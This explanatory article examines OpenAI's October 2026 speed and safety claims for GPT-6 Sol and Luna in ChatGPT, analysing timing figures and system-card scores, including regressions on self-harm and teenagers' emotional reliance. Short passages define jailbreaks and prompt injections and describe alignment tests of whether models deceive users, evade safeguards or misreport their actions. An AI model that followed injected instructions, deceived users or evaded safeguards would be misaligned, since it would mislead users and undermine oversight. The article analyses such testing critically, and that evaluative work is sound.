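# GPT-6 in ChatGPT: OpenAI's claims of faster and safer responses, October 2026

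## What OpenAI released in October 2026 and what it claimed

GPT-6 is a family of large language models from OpenAI. A large language model is a program that learns to write by training on huge amounts of text. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began moving ordinary ChatGPT conversations to two members of the family, GPT-6 Sol and the lighter GPT-6 Luna. It said they respond faster than the GPT-5.6 models they replaced and are safer. OpenAI also introduced Intelligent UI, a feature that lets answers include buttons, charts and small working tools as well as text. It published a system card for the two models, which reports their safety tests and safeguards.

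### Who got what

*OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 and 'Intelligent UI' in ChatGPT* (Levytam, 2026) reported that paid plans other than the low-cost Go would get the update on 7 October, and that Free and Go users would start getting it a day later. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got the Sol model, and Free and Go users got Luna, according to *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews.

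Sol seems considerably more capable than Luna, judging by what OpenAI charges developers. When the models first went on sale in September, Sol cost $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, while Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, a twentieth as much (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. Price is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that a result for Sol also holds for Luna, the model that people on the free plan use.

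The October update, and OpenAI's claims about it, covered only conversations in ChatGPT. 杨 reported that the models did not change in Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer jobs that involve documents and apps, or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI also kept the products separate when it released a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Its *Notas de lanzamiento* (2026), the Spanish edition of its release notes, says that Terra is for "Work and Codex, not Chat".

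### Reasoning effort and interactive answers

Sol and Luna are reasoning models. Before they write an answer, they can generate working in which they try approaches and correct mistakes. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this working they do. In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider for this setting. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) described it as a choice of "how much thought ChatGPT puts into each response". Free users got a Think button for harder questions. With the October models, Intelligent UI worked at settings from Instant, the quickest, up to Extra High. It did not yet work with a separate option called Pro, which runs on a larger model, GPT-6 Astra.

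The setting affects both speed and safety, the subjects of OpenAI's two claims. More working usually means a longer wait, so a speed comparison is of little use unless it gives the setting on each side. Safety scores can also change with the setting, since a model that has worked through a request may handle it differently from one that answers at once. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the GPT-5.6 models it put into ChatGPT in August at the lowest settings, because those account for "the vast majority of usage". That is a sensible choice for a chatbot, but the tests don't show how the same models behave at Extra High.

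Intelligent UI (user interface) changes what an answer looks like. For example, a user who wants to divide a restaurant bill with friends can ask for a bill splitter and get a small form inside the conversation, which shows a new result each time the user changes the amounts. An ordinary chatbot would explain the arithmetic, or do it once for the numbers in the question. 杨 listed the bill splitter among OpenAI's examples, along with a savings calculator, simple games, and a road trip whose stops appear on a map.

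OpenAI showed reporters two more examples on launch day. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, described an answer about assembling a seven-speed bicycle, with a picture of each main part and a button for more detail. The other example was a plan for a lamb roast that recalculated the quantities when the user changed the number of guests. The model builds these answers from a library of ready-made components. Simple questions still get plain text, though users can always ask for something interactive. Aarush Selvan, an OpenAI product manager, told the reporters that for everyday jobs such as planning a trip, "the most helpful answers aren't just text". Wheatley thought the idea was not entirely original, since Google had introduced a similar feature with Gemini 3 in 2025.

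A second change matters more for the speed claim. Reasoning models have usually finished reasoning before answering. The October update lets ChatGPT start answering while it is still reasoning or searching the web, and add to the answer as it goes. Users therefore see something sooner, whether or not the full answer arrives earlier.

### Safer than what?

The claim that GPT-6 is "safer" depends on which model it is compared with. That model is easy to mistake because OpenAI had released so many models in the months before October and had given different versions the same name. In the system card for its August release, OpenAI told versions of GPT-5.6 apart by month, using "August" for the models going into ChatGPT conversations and "July" for those that stayed in Work and Codex. The same method works for GPT-6.

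| Version | Release in 2026 | Where people could use it |
|---|---|---|
| July GPT-5.6 models | 9 July | Still in Work and Codex in August |
| August GPT-5.6 models | 6 August | ChatGPT conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | A limited set of organisations, then paid ChatGPT plans and developers |
| September models (GPT-6 Sol and Luna) | 22 September | On sale to developers |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | Work, Codex and developers |
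| October models (GPT-6 Sol and Luna) | 7 and 8 October | ChatGPT conversations |

Astra is the largest of these. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI built it in its biggest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips. OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT customers within days of its debut, so GPT-6 had already reached ChatGPT before October. In October, OpenAI changed the model behind ordinary conversations, including those of free users.

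The September models are smaller and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained them "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", and Franzen placed them above their GPT-5.6 predecessors on standard tests and below Astra. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described in *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), the Croatian edition of its release notes, as better than GPT-6 Sol at programming, professional work and operating a computer. The October models are versions of Sol and Luna that OpenAI adapted for conversation. They have the same names as the September models, so anyone who reads a test result for "GPT-6 Sol" has to check which model it refers to.

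OpenAI's October safety claims compare the October models with the August GPT-5.6 models. This baseline suits the question most ChatGPT users would ask, which is whether the chatbot became safer when the model behind it changed. But the comparison does not show whether adapting Sol for conversation made it more or less safe than the September Sol, or how Sol compares with Astra. 杨 reported that the October models took over some of Astra's safety improvements, but not necessarily all.

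OpenAI's own figures for the August models show how much the baseline can matter. On a test using difficult prompts about violent crime, where a higher score is better, OpenAI gave the August GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.959. The original GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model, had scored 0.913, its May update 0.959 and its June update 0.967. A company could therefore truthfully report that the August model was safer than the original on this test, level with the May update or slightly worse than the June one. The decline from the June score is small, and OpenAI warned that its results vary somewhat from run to run, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. The choice of category matters too. On prompts about nonviolent crime, the August model scored 0.997, higher than the June update's 0.987.

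OpenAI advised against comparing scores across system cards because its test questions, content rules and grading programs change over time. It wrote that scores from older cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with new ones. A fair comparison requires testing both models in the same round. If OpenAI left a version out of that round, readers cannot tell from the card how the new model compares with it.

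The word "safe" is also ambiguous. OpenAI called Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", where "aligned" means, roughly, that a model does what its developers and users intend and does not deceive them or evade their controls. But OpenAI also announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. So Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, but was also more dangerous in the hands of someone who got past its protections. OpenAI's October comparison with GPT-5.6 is mainly about how the models behave, and an improvement there does not mean that the models are capable of less harm.

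OpenAI's safety site, *Deployment safety*, lists a further update to Luna dated 29 October, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Results for those models are not evidence about the ones OpenAI released on 7 and 8 October.

### The claims and the evidence behind them

OpenAI emphasized speed in its publicity. On its Swedish website, it summarized the launch in one sentence that promises "snabbare svar" ("faster answers") with visual content and interactive features but doesn't mention safety. Press coverage included both claims. In *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, Kanchwala (2026) wrote that OpenAI "says it offers faster responses and stronger safety".

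Both claims are narrower in detail than in the headlines. The main speed claim is that GPT-6 starts answering questions that need a web search after a 44% shorter wait, on average, than GPT-5.6, with both models at the Instant setting. OpenAI also compared the models on an internal test of everyday agent tasks, in which the model carries out a job in several steps. 杨 reported that GPT-6 at Extra High began to answer about as soon as GPT-5.6 did at Medium, and scored higher overall than GPT-5.6 at Extra High. This comparison may be more interesting to people with hard questions, since it suggests that they can ask for more reasoning without waiting longer for the answer to start.

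OpenAI claimed safety improvements in specific areas. According to 杨's summary of the system card, the company had strengthened its training against dangerous misuse in cybersecurity, biology and violence. It found the new models better than the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT at resisting attempts to get round their restrictions, and less likely to deceive users or evade safeguards. It also disclosed that they did worse than before on some tests of harmful content. These claims are much more modest than what OpenAI had said of Astra a month earlier, and easier to check because each corresponds to a test.

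Those tests take up most of the October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Some cover how the models respond to requests for harmful material, with separate sections on especially difficult prompts, users under 18 and images. Others cover attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model give help it was trained to refuse, sometimes over many turns of conversation. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's.

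The card also covers answers that could hurt somebody if they were bad. It has sections on health and mental health, one of which uses simulated users who are deliberately difficult, and a section on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. OpenAI drew partly on cases that users had flagged to test for hallucinations. The last large group of tests covers alignment. OpenAI gave the models simulated tasks obstructed by a restriction, a warning or a broken search tool, and checked whether they respected the limits and reported honestly what they had done.

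OpenAI produced all of this evidence, both the timings and the safety results. It chose the tests, the settings and the models to compare, and it has an interest in the results looking good. The results are still worth considering, because few outsiders could repeat the tests under the same conditions, and because OpenAI included scores that fell, which a company that wanted only good news would have left out. Outsiders can check the speed claim more easily, since anyone with an account and a stopwatch can time how long ChatGPT takes to begin an answer. However, the GPT-5.6 timings became harder to repeat once OpenAI had replaced those models.

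## How much sooner ChatGPT starts answering

OpenAI's speed figures for the October models measure the wait between sending a question and seeing the first part of the answer. "Faster responses" could also mean that words appear more quickly once the answer has begun, or that the whole answer is finished sooner. A change can improve one of these and leave the others the same or make them worse. For instance, a model that writes slightly faster but gives answers twice as long takes longer to finish.

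If a model does all its reasoning before it replies, the time to a complete answer is the wait before the answer starts plus the answer's length divided by the output speed. For example, if the wait is 10 seconds and the answer is 480 tokens (about 360 words), a model that writes 80 tokens per second needs another 6 seconds, so the user has the whole answer after 16 seconds. Output speed also affects the wait, because the model produces its reasoning token by token too.

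OpenAI announced other speed improvements that autumn that are easy to confuse with the October claim. ADSLZone's *OpenAI acelera ChatGPT de golpe* (2026) reported in early October that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would become up to 50% faster, according to an OpenAI employee, without users having to switch anything on. Neither is one of the October models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also describe a $500-a-month plan, introduced on 29 September, whose subscribers can use Astra in Work and Codex on a faster service tier called Ultrafast. The model is the same on that tier, so speed depends partly on how OpenAI runs a model. This could also explain some of the difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in ChatGPT.

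### Answering while thinking

Suppose a user asks whether a ferry is running tomorrow. A reasoning model that works in the older way first reasons about the question and determines that it needs current information. It writes a search query, and software outside the model runs the search and returns text from web pages. The model reads this text and may then open one of the pages or search again. The user sees the first word of the answer only after all the reasoning, searching and reading is finished.

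Since the October update, ChatGPT can begin the answer before that work is finished and, according to OpenAI's note of 7 October, add the rest without another prompt. For the ferry question, it could begin with the usual timetable while it looks for notices about tomorrow, and add the operator's notice when it finds one. (ChatGPT on the web had already begun showing interactive content before it was complete in August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), an earlier edition of the notes.)

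ChatGPT can start answering sooner without finishing sooner. The table continues the illustrative example, in which the wait falls by 44%, from 10 seconds to 5.6. The 44% is OpenAI's figure for questions that need a web search, but all the times are invented.

| Illustrative case | Answer starts | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| All reasoning and searching come first | 10 s | 16 s |
| The model needs less reasoning and searching | 5.6 s | 11.6 s |
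| The model does the same work but writes its opening early | 5.6 s | 16 s |
| The opening comes early and later needs a 2-second correction | 5.6 s | 18 s |

The estimate of 16 seconds for a complete answer with an early opening assumes that the model does one thing at a time. If it stops reasoning to write a sentence, the rest of the reasoning is delayed by the same amount, and the full answer arrives no sooner. But a search runs on other computers while the model waits, so the model could use that time to write and complete the answer a little before 16 seconds. OpenAI's note covers both thinking and using tools, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the writing happens during each.

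How soon an answer starts arguably matters more to most people than how soon it finishes. Adults read at roughly 240 words a minute, so a 360-word answer takes about a minute and a half to read. Readers will hardly notice whether the full text arrives after 12 seconds or 16, because either way it stays well ahead of them. OpenAI described the benefit this way: "You can start reading before the full answer is ready." An early start also lets users stop ChatGPT sooner if they see that it has misunderstood them.

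The argument is weaker when people can't use any of an answer until it is complete. Someone who wants a table to copy, or a recommendation based on comparing all the options, still has to wait for the end. It is even weaker for jobs that ChatGPT carries out in several steps, where the user mainly wants the job done.

### When later findings contradict the opening

A model that reasons before answering can correct mistakes before the user sees them. ChatGPT loses some of this protection when it starts to answer early.

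In the ferry example, ChatGPT might start by saying that the ferry runs every day in summer, then find a notice about a strike and add it further down. A user who keeps reading gets the right answer, but one who stops after the first line goes to the harbour for nothing. With the older method, that person would have waited a few seconds longer and probably seen the strike at the top of the answer.

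An early mistake can also skew the rest of the answer, because a language model chooses each word partly based on the words it has already written. For example, the model might treat the strike notice as out of date because that fits what it has just told the user. Even if it corrects itself plainly, the answer then contains two incompatible statements, and the reader has to work out which is true.

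How often this happens depends on what the model puts in its opening. It could give only background that search results are unlikely to contradict, such as the fact that strong winds sometimes stop ferries. That would be safe but not very helpful, because the user asked about tomorrow. An opening that addresses the question more directly makes the shorter wait more useful, but is also more likely to be wrong. A careful design would probably let the model start early on some questions and wait on others, especially when someone might act on the first line.

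In its note of 7 October, OpenAI mentions only additions to an answer. It doesn't say whether ChatGPT edits an opening that a later finding contradicts, corrects it lower down, or marks it as provisional from the start. It also gives no error rate for openings.

A tester could measure this rate fairly easily by saving the first few sentences of many answers, comparing them with the finished versions, and counting how often the two conflict and how often ChatGPT points out the change. An ordinary accuracy test may miss the problem, because a grader who sees only the finished ferry answer could reasonably mark it correct.

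### The 44% figure

杨 reported a 44% cut in the average wait for web-search questions at the Instant setting. If this holds for ordinary users, many would notice it, since most use of ChatGPT is at the lowest settings.

A 44% shorter wait means ChatGPT starts answering about 1.8 times as fast, or 79% faster, since 10 divided by 5.6 is 1.79. Percentages for waiting time and speed therefore can't be compared directly. ADSLZone reported "up to 50% faster" for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. If that means one and a half times the speed, it shortens the time for a given amount of output by a third. That figure is also a maximum, whereas OpenAI's 44% is an average.

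Answering before a search is complete could account for much of the improvement. At Instant, a model does little reasoning, so most of the wait on a question that needs a search probably comes from searching and reading the results. But GPT-6 might also search fewer times, choose better queries or read less of each page, and OpenAI might have made the search system faster. Those changes would also complete the answer sooner. The 44% figure could reflect any mixture of these causes, so it doesn't show whether users get complete answers sooner.

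The measured wait also depends on whether OpenAI counted the start of an answer as the first word of any kind or the first sentence that addresses the question. The two can be far apart in ChatGPT Voice. Since 15 October, its model has used a wider range of short phrases to let people know that it is searching, according to OpenAI. These phrases are better than silence, but they don't answer the question. If text answers began with similar phrases and OpenAI measured only to the first word, the measured wait could fall a lot while users waited just as long for information.

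An average can hide a lot of variation. Suppose that half of the test questions had a 4-second wait with GPT-5.6 and the other half had a 16-second wait, for an average of 10 seconds. If GPT-6 cut the long waits to 7.2 seconds and left the short ones unchanged, the average would fall by 44% to 5.6 seconds, even though half of the questions had no improvement. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Calculating the percentage reduction for each question and then averaging those percentages would give 27.5% from the same timings.

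OpenAI has published more detail in the past. When it introduced the reasoning model GPT-5.1 Thinking in 2025, it reported results on a representative range of ChatGPT tasks. The model was about twice as fast as its predecessor on the quickest tasks and about twice as slow on the slowest. An average could have made the two models look nearly the same. With the breakdown, people with hard questions learned that they might wait longer, and OpenAI could explain that the model was spending the extra time on the problem.

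杨's account of the 44% result has no comparable breakdown and omits the number of questions, the waits in seconds, the spread, and the time to a complete answer. The original wait matters to users because a 44% cut would save 0.44 seconds of a one-second wait but 8.8 seconds of a twenty-second one. The account also doesn't make clear whether "GPT-6 Instant" means Sol, Luna or both.

The choice of questions also limits the result. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it wrote that a billion people a week were using ChatGPT for quick questions, web searches, planning, research and advice. Many of those conversations need no search. At Instant, the model can start answering such questions almost at once, so there is little delay to reduce. The improvement might be much smaller than 44%, or zero. OpenAI's general promise of faster answers is therefore broader than this measurement can support.

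### Extra High against Medium

OpenAI's other comparison, on everyday agent tasks, uses two baselines. 杨 reported that GPT-6 at Extra High had roughly the same wait as GPT-5.6 at Medium and a higher score than GPT-5.6 at Extra High. Using both baselines is reasonable because people choosing a setting care about both wait and quality. GPT-6 at Extra High probably also outscored GPT-5.6 at Medium, since GPT-5.6 is unlikely to have scored higher at Medium than at Extra High.

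Answering while thinking changes what the wait before the first word measures. When a model had to finish reasoning first, the wait roughly showed how much reasoning it had done, so a model that started as soon at Extra High as its predecessor did at Medium had clearly become more efficient. A model that can start answering partway through its reasoning could begin at about the same time at every setting and do most of the extra work afterwards. The wait at Extra High would then be short however long the whole task took.

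The score probably reflects all of that later work, since tests of agent tasks usually grade the finished job. If OpenAI's test did so, the comparison combines how soon the answer starts with how good the finished result is. Both numbers can be right and still mislead readers about how quickly a user gets the better result. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the time to completion next to the score, for both models and at each setting. Without that figure, the test is stronger evidence of GPT-6's quality on these tasks than of its speed.

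Token use would help to fill the gap, since a model that writes fewer tokens at the same output speed finishes earlier. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that GPT-5.6 Sol was 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This could mean 54% fewer tokens for the same task, or 54% more work for each token, which comes to about 35% fewer tokens. 杨's report on GPT-6 has no token figure, and the July figure can't be used instead because it concerns an earlier model and programming tasks.

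Readers can't tell from the setting names whether GPT-6 does the same amount of reasoning faster or does less of it. "Extra High" is a label on a ChatGPT control, and OpenAI can change how much reasoning it stands for from one model to the next. If GPT-6 does less reasoning at Extra High than GPT-5.6 did, it will start answering sooner for that reason alone. Users have little reason to mind if the answers are at least as good, and the higher score suggests that they were on this test.

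杨's report also leaves out what the tasks were, how much the scores differed and how long the waits were. A narrow lead on a small set of tasks could be due to chance, and "about as soon" could mean a difference of several seconds.

### Timing ChatGPT from outside

Outsiders can check these results only by timing the October models in ChatGPT itself. It is easier to time GPT-6 Sol and Luna through the API, OpenAI's interface for developers, but those are the September models. When OpenAI added them to Work and Codex on 22 September, it described them as "separate from the models available in Chat". Developers also choose the model's instructions and tools, and an API test without ChatGPT's search system leaves out what is probably the largest part of the wait on a web question. API timings could show that the September Sol writes quickly, but they are poor evidence about the 44%.

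A screen recording is enough to time ChatGPT's first text, its first real information and the end of its answer. The tester should note the plan, model and reasoning setting, and repeat the same questions at different times of day, because busy servers and slow connections add to the wait.

A test with few questions can give only a rough estimate of how much waits have shortened. Suppose waits typically vary by about 60% of their average and the true reduction is 44%. A tester who asks each model 20 questions could easily measure a reduction anywhere from 23% to 65%. With 100 questions each, the likely range narrows to 35–53%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a few people's impressions of a faster ChatGPT can't confirm or refute OpenAI's number. OpenAI can run thousands of questions, so in its own test chance is a smaller concern than the choice of questions.

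The comparison also requires timings of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. People who recorded the August models before the switch have a baseline if their recordings show the setting. Anyone who started later can still measure how many seconds GPT-6 takes to begin and finish answering, which would at least provide figures missing from the press account. The test date also matters for Luna, because timings made after the 29 October update may be of a later version.

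## Tests of harmful content for adults and teenagers

OpenAI's content tests check how a model responds in sensitive conversations, such as when a user mentions suicide or asks for a description of an injury. According to press reports of the October card, the October models did worse than the August GPT-5.6 models on several of these tests. In the tests for adults, Sol did worse on self-harm, and Luna did worse on self-harm, gore and sexual content. In the tests for users under 18, both models did much worse on emotional reliance, and Luna also did worse on sexual content. OpenAI explained some of these results better than others.

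### Safe completions

Older chat models mostly either complied with a request or refused it, which works badly when the same question could come from a worried person or a dangerous one. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed may have just felt dizzy in the bathroom. A refusal leaves that person without help, but a very detailed answer might teach somebody else to make the gas.

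In a safe completion, the model gives as much of the answer as it safely can. Here it might name the products to keep apart and tell the user to get into fresh air, but leave out quantities and methods. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models to do this so they could answer sensitive questions safely instead of simply refusing, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

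OpenAI also used "Safe Completions" as the heading for the content tests in its October card, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card's "safe completion rate" measures only whether the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the August models, has a nearly identical measure called "not_unsafe". A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on either measure, so OpenAI has to test separately whether its models turn down harmless requests.

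In each test case, the model writes ChatGPT's next reply in a conversation, and a second language model, the grader, decides whether the reply breaks the relevant policy. The score is the share of replies that pass, from 0 to 1, and doesn't reflect how severely the other replies break the policy.

OpenAI's models had scored close to full marks on an older set of tests, so the company built a new set from difficult ChatGPT conversations, concentrating on situations its existing models handled poorly. When it released GPT-5.1 in 2025, OpenAI described these conversations as close to a "worst case". They are typically very long, and an earlier model has already misbehaved in them. This makes them harder because a language model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text. If ChatGPT has spent fifty messages playing a teenager's boyfriend, the model being tested has to drop a role it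 would otherwise probably continue.

OpenAI runs the tests on the model alone, without system-level safeguards. In ChatGPT, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) might block an unsafe reply before the user sees it. Another safeguard, which OpenAI calls safety context, combines warning signs from several conversations. The tests therefore show whether the model itself became safer, but some replies that fail them would never reach a user.

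The August scores come from the lowest reasoning setting, so a fair comparison requires the same setting for the October models. Scores at that setting may understate how safely the models answer at higher ones, because OpenAI says reasoning helps them follow its policies. The setting also varies within the October card. OpenAI used the highest effort to test whether the models respect warnings, 杨 reported, so that result and the content scores may reflect quite different conditions.

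OpenAI tested Astra on "agentic" safe completions, which check whether a model takes harmful actions as well as whether it writes harmful text. Some of the cases were ChatGPT conversations in which the model could use connected services. The October card has no section for these tests, although the October models are meant for ordinary conversations.

### Which scores fell

The table gives the August scores, which are OpenAI's baseline for comparison, and marks the October regressions that press reports named. A dash means that press reports named no regression, so the score may have risen, stayed the same, or fallen by too little for anyone to mention.

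| Test | August Sol | August Luna | October regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | | | |
| Violent crime | 0.959 | 0.957 | – |
| Nonviolent crime | 0.997 | 0.990 | – |
| Extremism | 0.906 | 0.925 | – |
| Hate | 0.982 | 0.965 | – |
| Self-harm | 0.934 | 0.932 | Sol and Luna |
| Gore | 0.765 | 0.865 | Luna |
| Sexual content | 0.914 | 0.974 | Luna |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.922 | 0.966 | – |
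| **Users under 18** | | | |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.865 | 0.857 | – |
| Sexual content | 0.971 | 0.984 | Luna |
| Eating disorders | 0.808 | 0.810 | – |
| Emotional reliance | 0.921 | 0.927 | Sol and Luna |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.977 | – |
| Gore | 0.872 | 0.867 | – |
| **Image inputs** | | | |
| Hate | 0.986 | 0.984 | – |
| Extremism | 0.950 | 0.930 | – |
| Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.909 | – |
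| Erotic content | 0.986 | 0.994 | – |

Self-harm is probably the most worrying of the adult regressions, because both models got worse and a bad reply to someone who is thinking about suicide can do serious harm. Scores on this test had risen from 0.844 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.937 for its June update, and the August models roughly kept that improvement. A drop to 0.92 would be a small setback, but a drop to 0.85 would return ChatGPT to about the level of the original GPT-5.5 Instant.

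The self-harm result is also a little surprising. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety tests, including harder self-harm cases in which no single message reveals what the user may intend. The October models have some of Astra's safety improvements, but they did worse on the self-harm test than the models they replaced. The October models' smaller size could be part of the reason, or OpenAI may have weakened something when it adapted them for conversation.

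Luna's scores on gore and sexual content were high before they regressed. In August it scored 0.865 on gore, the best of the six models OpenAI compared that month, and the original GPT-5.5 Instant had scored only 0.604. On sexual content, Luna scored 0.974 in August and Sol scored 0.914. Luna could therefore get noticeably worse in both categories and still do at least as well as Sol did in August. Sexual content involving minors is tested separately, and press reports mentioned no regression on that test.

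People also disagree about how much gore and sexual content matter. In *GPT-5.6*, an analysis of the original GPT-5.6 card, the blogger thezvi had no problem with gore for users who want it, and thought a bit more gore and sexual content was probably an improvement. But thezvi also treated a failure on gore as a warning sign, because a company that can't control gore may be failing to control something else. On that view, Luna's regression deserves attention even from readers who don't mind the content.

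Some of the adult tests seem to be small, which makes modest changes hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't publish their sizes in August, but every extremism score in that month's comparison matches a whole number of passes out of 53: 50 passes give 0.943, 49 give 0.925 and 48 give 0.906. The hate scores fit 57 cases in the same way. If those are the true sizes, August Sol passed only two fewer extremism cases than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. A change of that size in the October models' scores, in either direction, would also be weak evidence of a real difference.

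The image tests use disallowed requests that combine text with a picture, and the grader judges the model's reply. They do not cover pictures that ChatGPT makes. In August, Luna did slightly worse than Sol on three of the four image tests, and OpenAI noted a minor and only weakly significant regression for Luna on extremism. None of the October regressions named in press reports was on these tests.

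### The under-18 scores

OpenAI applies stricter rules to teenagers than to adults on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and services. In August, it published separate test scores for these rules for the first time. The August models did much better than GPT-5.5 Instant on some of these tests. On eating disorders, for example, Sol scored 0.808, compared with 0.635 for the June update.

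Emotional reliance is unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced a test for this in October 2025, when it updated GPT-5 to handle sensitive conversations better. The model should not encourage users of any age to form a relationship with it that shuts out other people. With teenagers, it should also refuse romantic roleplay and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a lonely 15-year-old writes that ChatGPT is the only one who understands her, a good reply would be kind and help her think of a person she could talk to. A reply should fail if it promises that ChatGPT will always be there for her and tells her she needs nobody else.

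Press reports gave the October scores for the three under-18 regressions. Subtracting a score from 1 gives the share of replies that failed.

| Under-18 test | Model | August score | October score | August failures | October failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Luna | 0.984 | 0.904 | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Emotional reliance | Sol | 0.921 | 0.770 | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| Emotional reliance | Luna | 0.927 | 0.734 | 7.3% | 26.6% |

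Luna's failures on sexual content rose sixfold, an increase that is much easier to miss when reported as a drop in score from 0.984 to 0.904. On emotional reliance, failures almost tripled for Sol and more than tripled for Luna.

Luna's results probably matter most for teenagers, because Luna is the model on the free plan and many teenagers are unlikely to pay for ChatGPT. On emotional reliance, both October models scored well below every model in OpenAI's August comparison, where the lowest score was 0.921. Luna's sexual-content score is less unusual, slightly above the original GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.888 but well below the 0.958 of that model's May update. Scores from different cards are only roughly comparable, but small changes in the test are unlikely to explain such a large gap in emotional reliance.

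These percentages come from cases that OpenAI picked for being difficult, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Luna's 9.6% failure rate means that it failed about one in ten of those cases, not that it gives one teenager in ten something sexual or that one in ten of its replies to teenagers is unsafe. Most teenagers' conversations are about things like homework and games, and don't involve anything the rule covers.

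An invented example shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose teenagers have 10 million conversations with Luna in a day, and one in a thousand is as difficult as the test cases. Of those 10,000 difficult conversations, 160 would get a disallowed reply at the August failure rate and 960 at the October rate. Ignoring failures in the easier conversations, the October number is about one in 10,000 of all conversations, but it would still mean 800 more bad replies a day than at the August rate. The example assumes that real difficult conversations resemble the test cases, and they may not.

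The relative change is more informative than either percentage. OpenAI built its hard tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, which should, if anything, favour newer models. A later model that makes different mistakes will tend to do better on those cases even if it is no safer overall. This makes it harder to dismiss the finding that both newer models did much worse on emotional reliance.

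Chance could explain Sol's fall of 0.151, but not very well. In August, OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the models on the under-18 tests, even though the eating-disorder score had risen by 0.173, so Sol's fall might not be significant either. OpenAI may have used few distinct conversations and had each model answer them several times, which would make the averages less reliable than they look. But Luna's score fell even more, and OpenAI attributes the drop to how the grader works.

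Measurements of live use would help to show how much the regressions matter. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it reported early measurements of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance in real conversations alongside its test scores. It said live measurements can show how common a problem is and detect changes in how people use the model. Their results can also differ from those of tests. The August Sol did worse on self-harm in simulated conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. A similar result for the October models would be reassuring, especially if OpenAI reported it separately for teenagers.

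### OpenAI's explanations

According to press reports of the October card, OpenAI responded to these results that human reviewers found the adult violations borderline and that the grader for emotional reliance is oversensitive to nicknames. It also said that the scores do not reflect a classifier that protects teenagers, and that the new models refuse harmless requests less often.

The human review covers the adult regressions, which were in self-harm for both models and in gore and sexual content for Luna. The review's explanation is plausible because the score is strictly pass or fail. If the policy allowed a wound in a horror story but not lingering detail, for example, one sentence too many would make a reply fail. A slight change in style could therefore make many replies fail without making any of them much worse.

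Whether this review is conclusive depends on which replies the reviewers read. If they read only replies that the grader had failed, they could find cases where it was too strict but not too lenient. They would also need to read the August models' failures. If those were equally borderline, the October models broke the rules more often, though only in minor ways. If the August failures were more serious, the new models could be safer overall despite their lower scores. A convincing review would mix replies from both versions, hide which model wrote each one, and rate how harmful they are.

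"Borderline" also means different things in different categories. In gore, it probably means a little too much blood, but in self-harm it could mean a sympathetic reply that fails to ask whether the user is in danger, which could badly hurt some users. The argument is therefore more reassuring about Luna's gore score than about self-harm. For sexual content, it is also somewhat reassuring that in August OpenAI had an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users.

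The nickname explanation applies to both models' results on emotional reliance among under-18s. An automatic grader checking for signs of attachment might fail an otherwise fine reply because it contains "buddy" or a pet name. This is an easy mistake to make, since nicknames often appear in conversations where someone is becoming attached to a chatbot.

But an oversensitive grader can't lower the score by itself if it judges both versions by the same standard, because it would have failed the August models for their nicknames as well. The explanation only works if the October models use nicknames more often, or use ones that the grader is more likely to fail. That change in behaviour isn't always harmless. There is little to worry about if ChatGPT calls a user Captain at his request, but the grader may be right to fail it if it starts calling a lonely 14-year-old "sweetheart".

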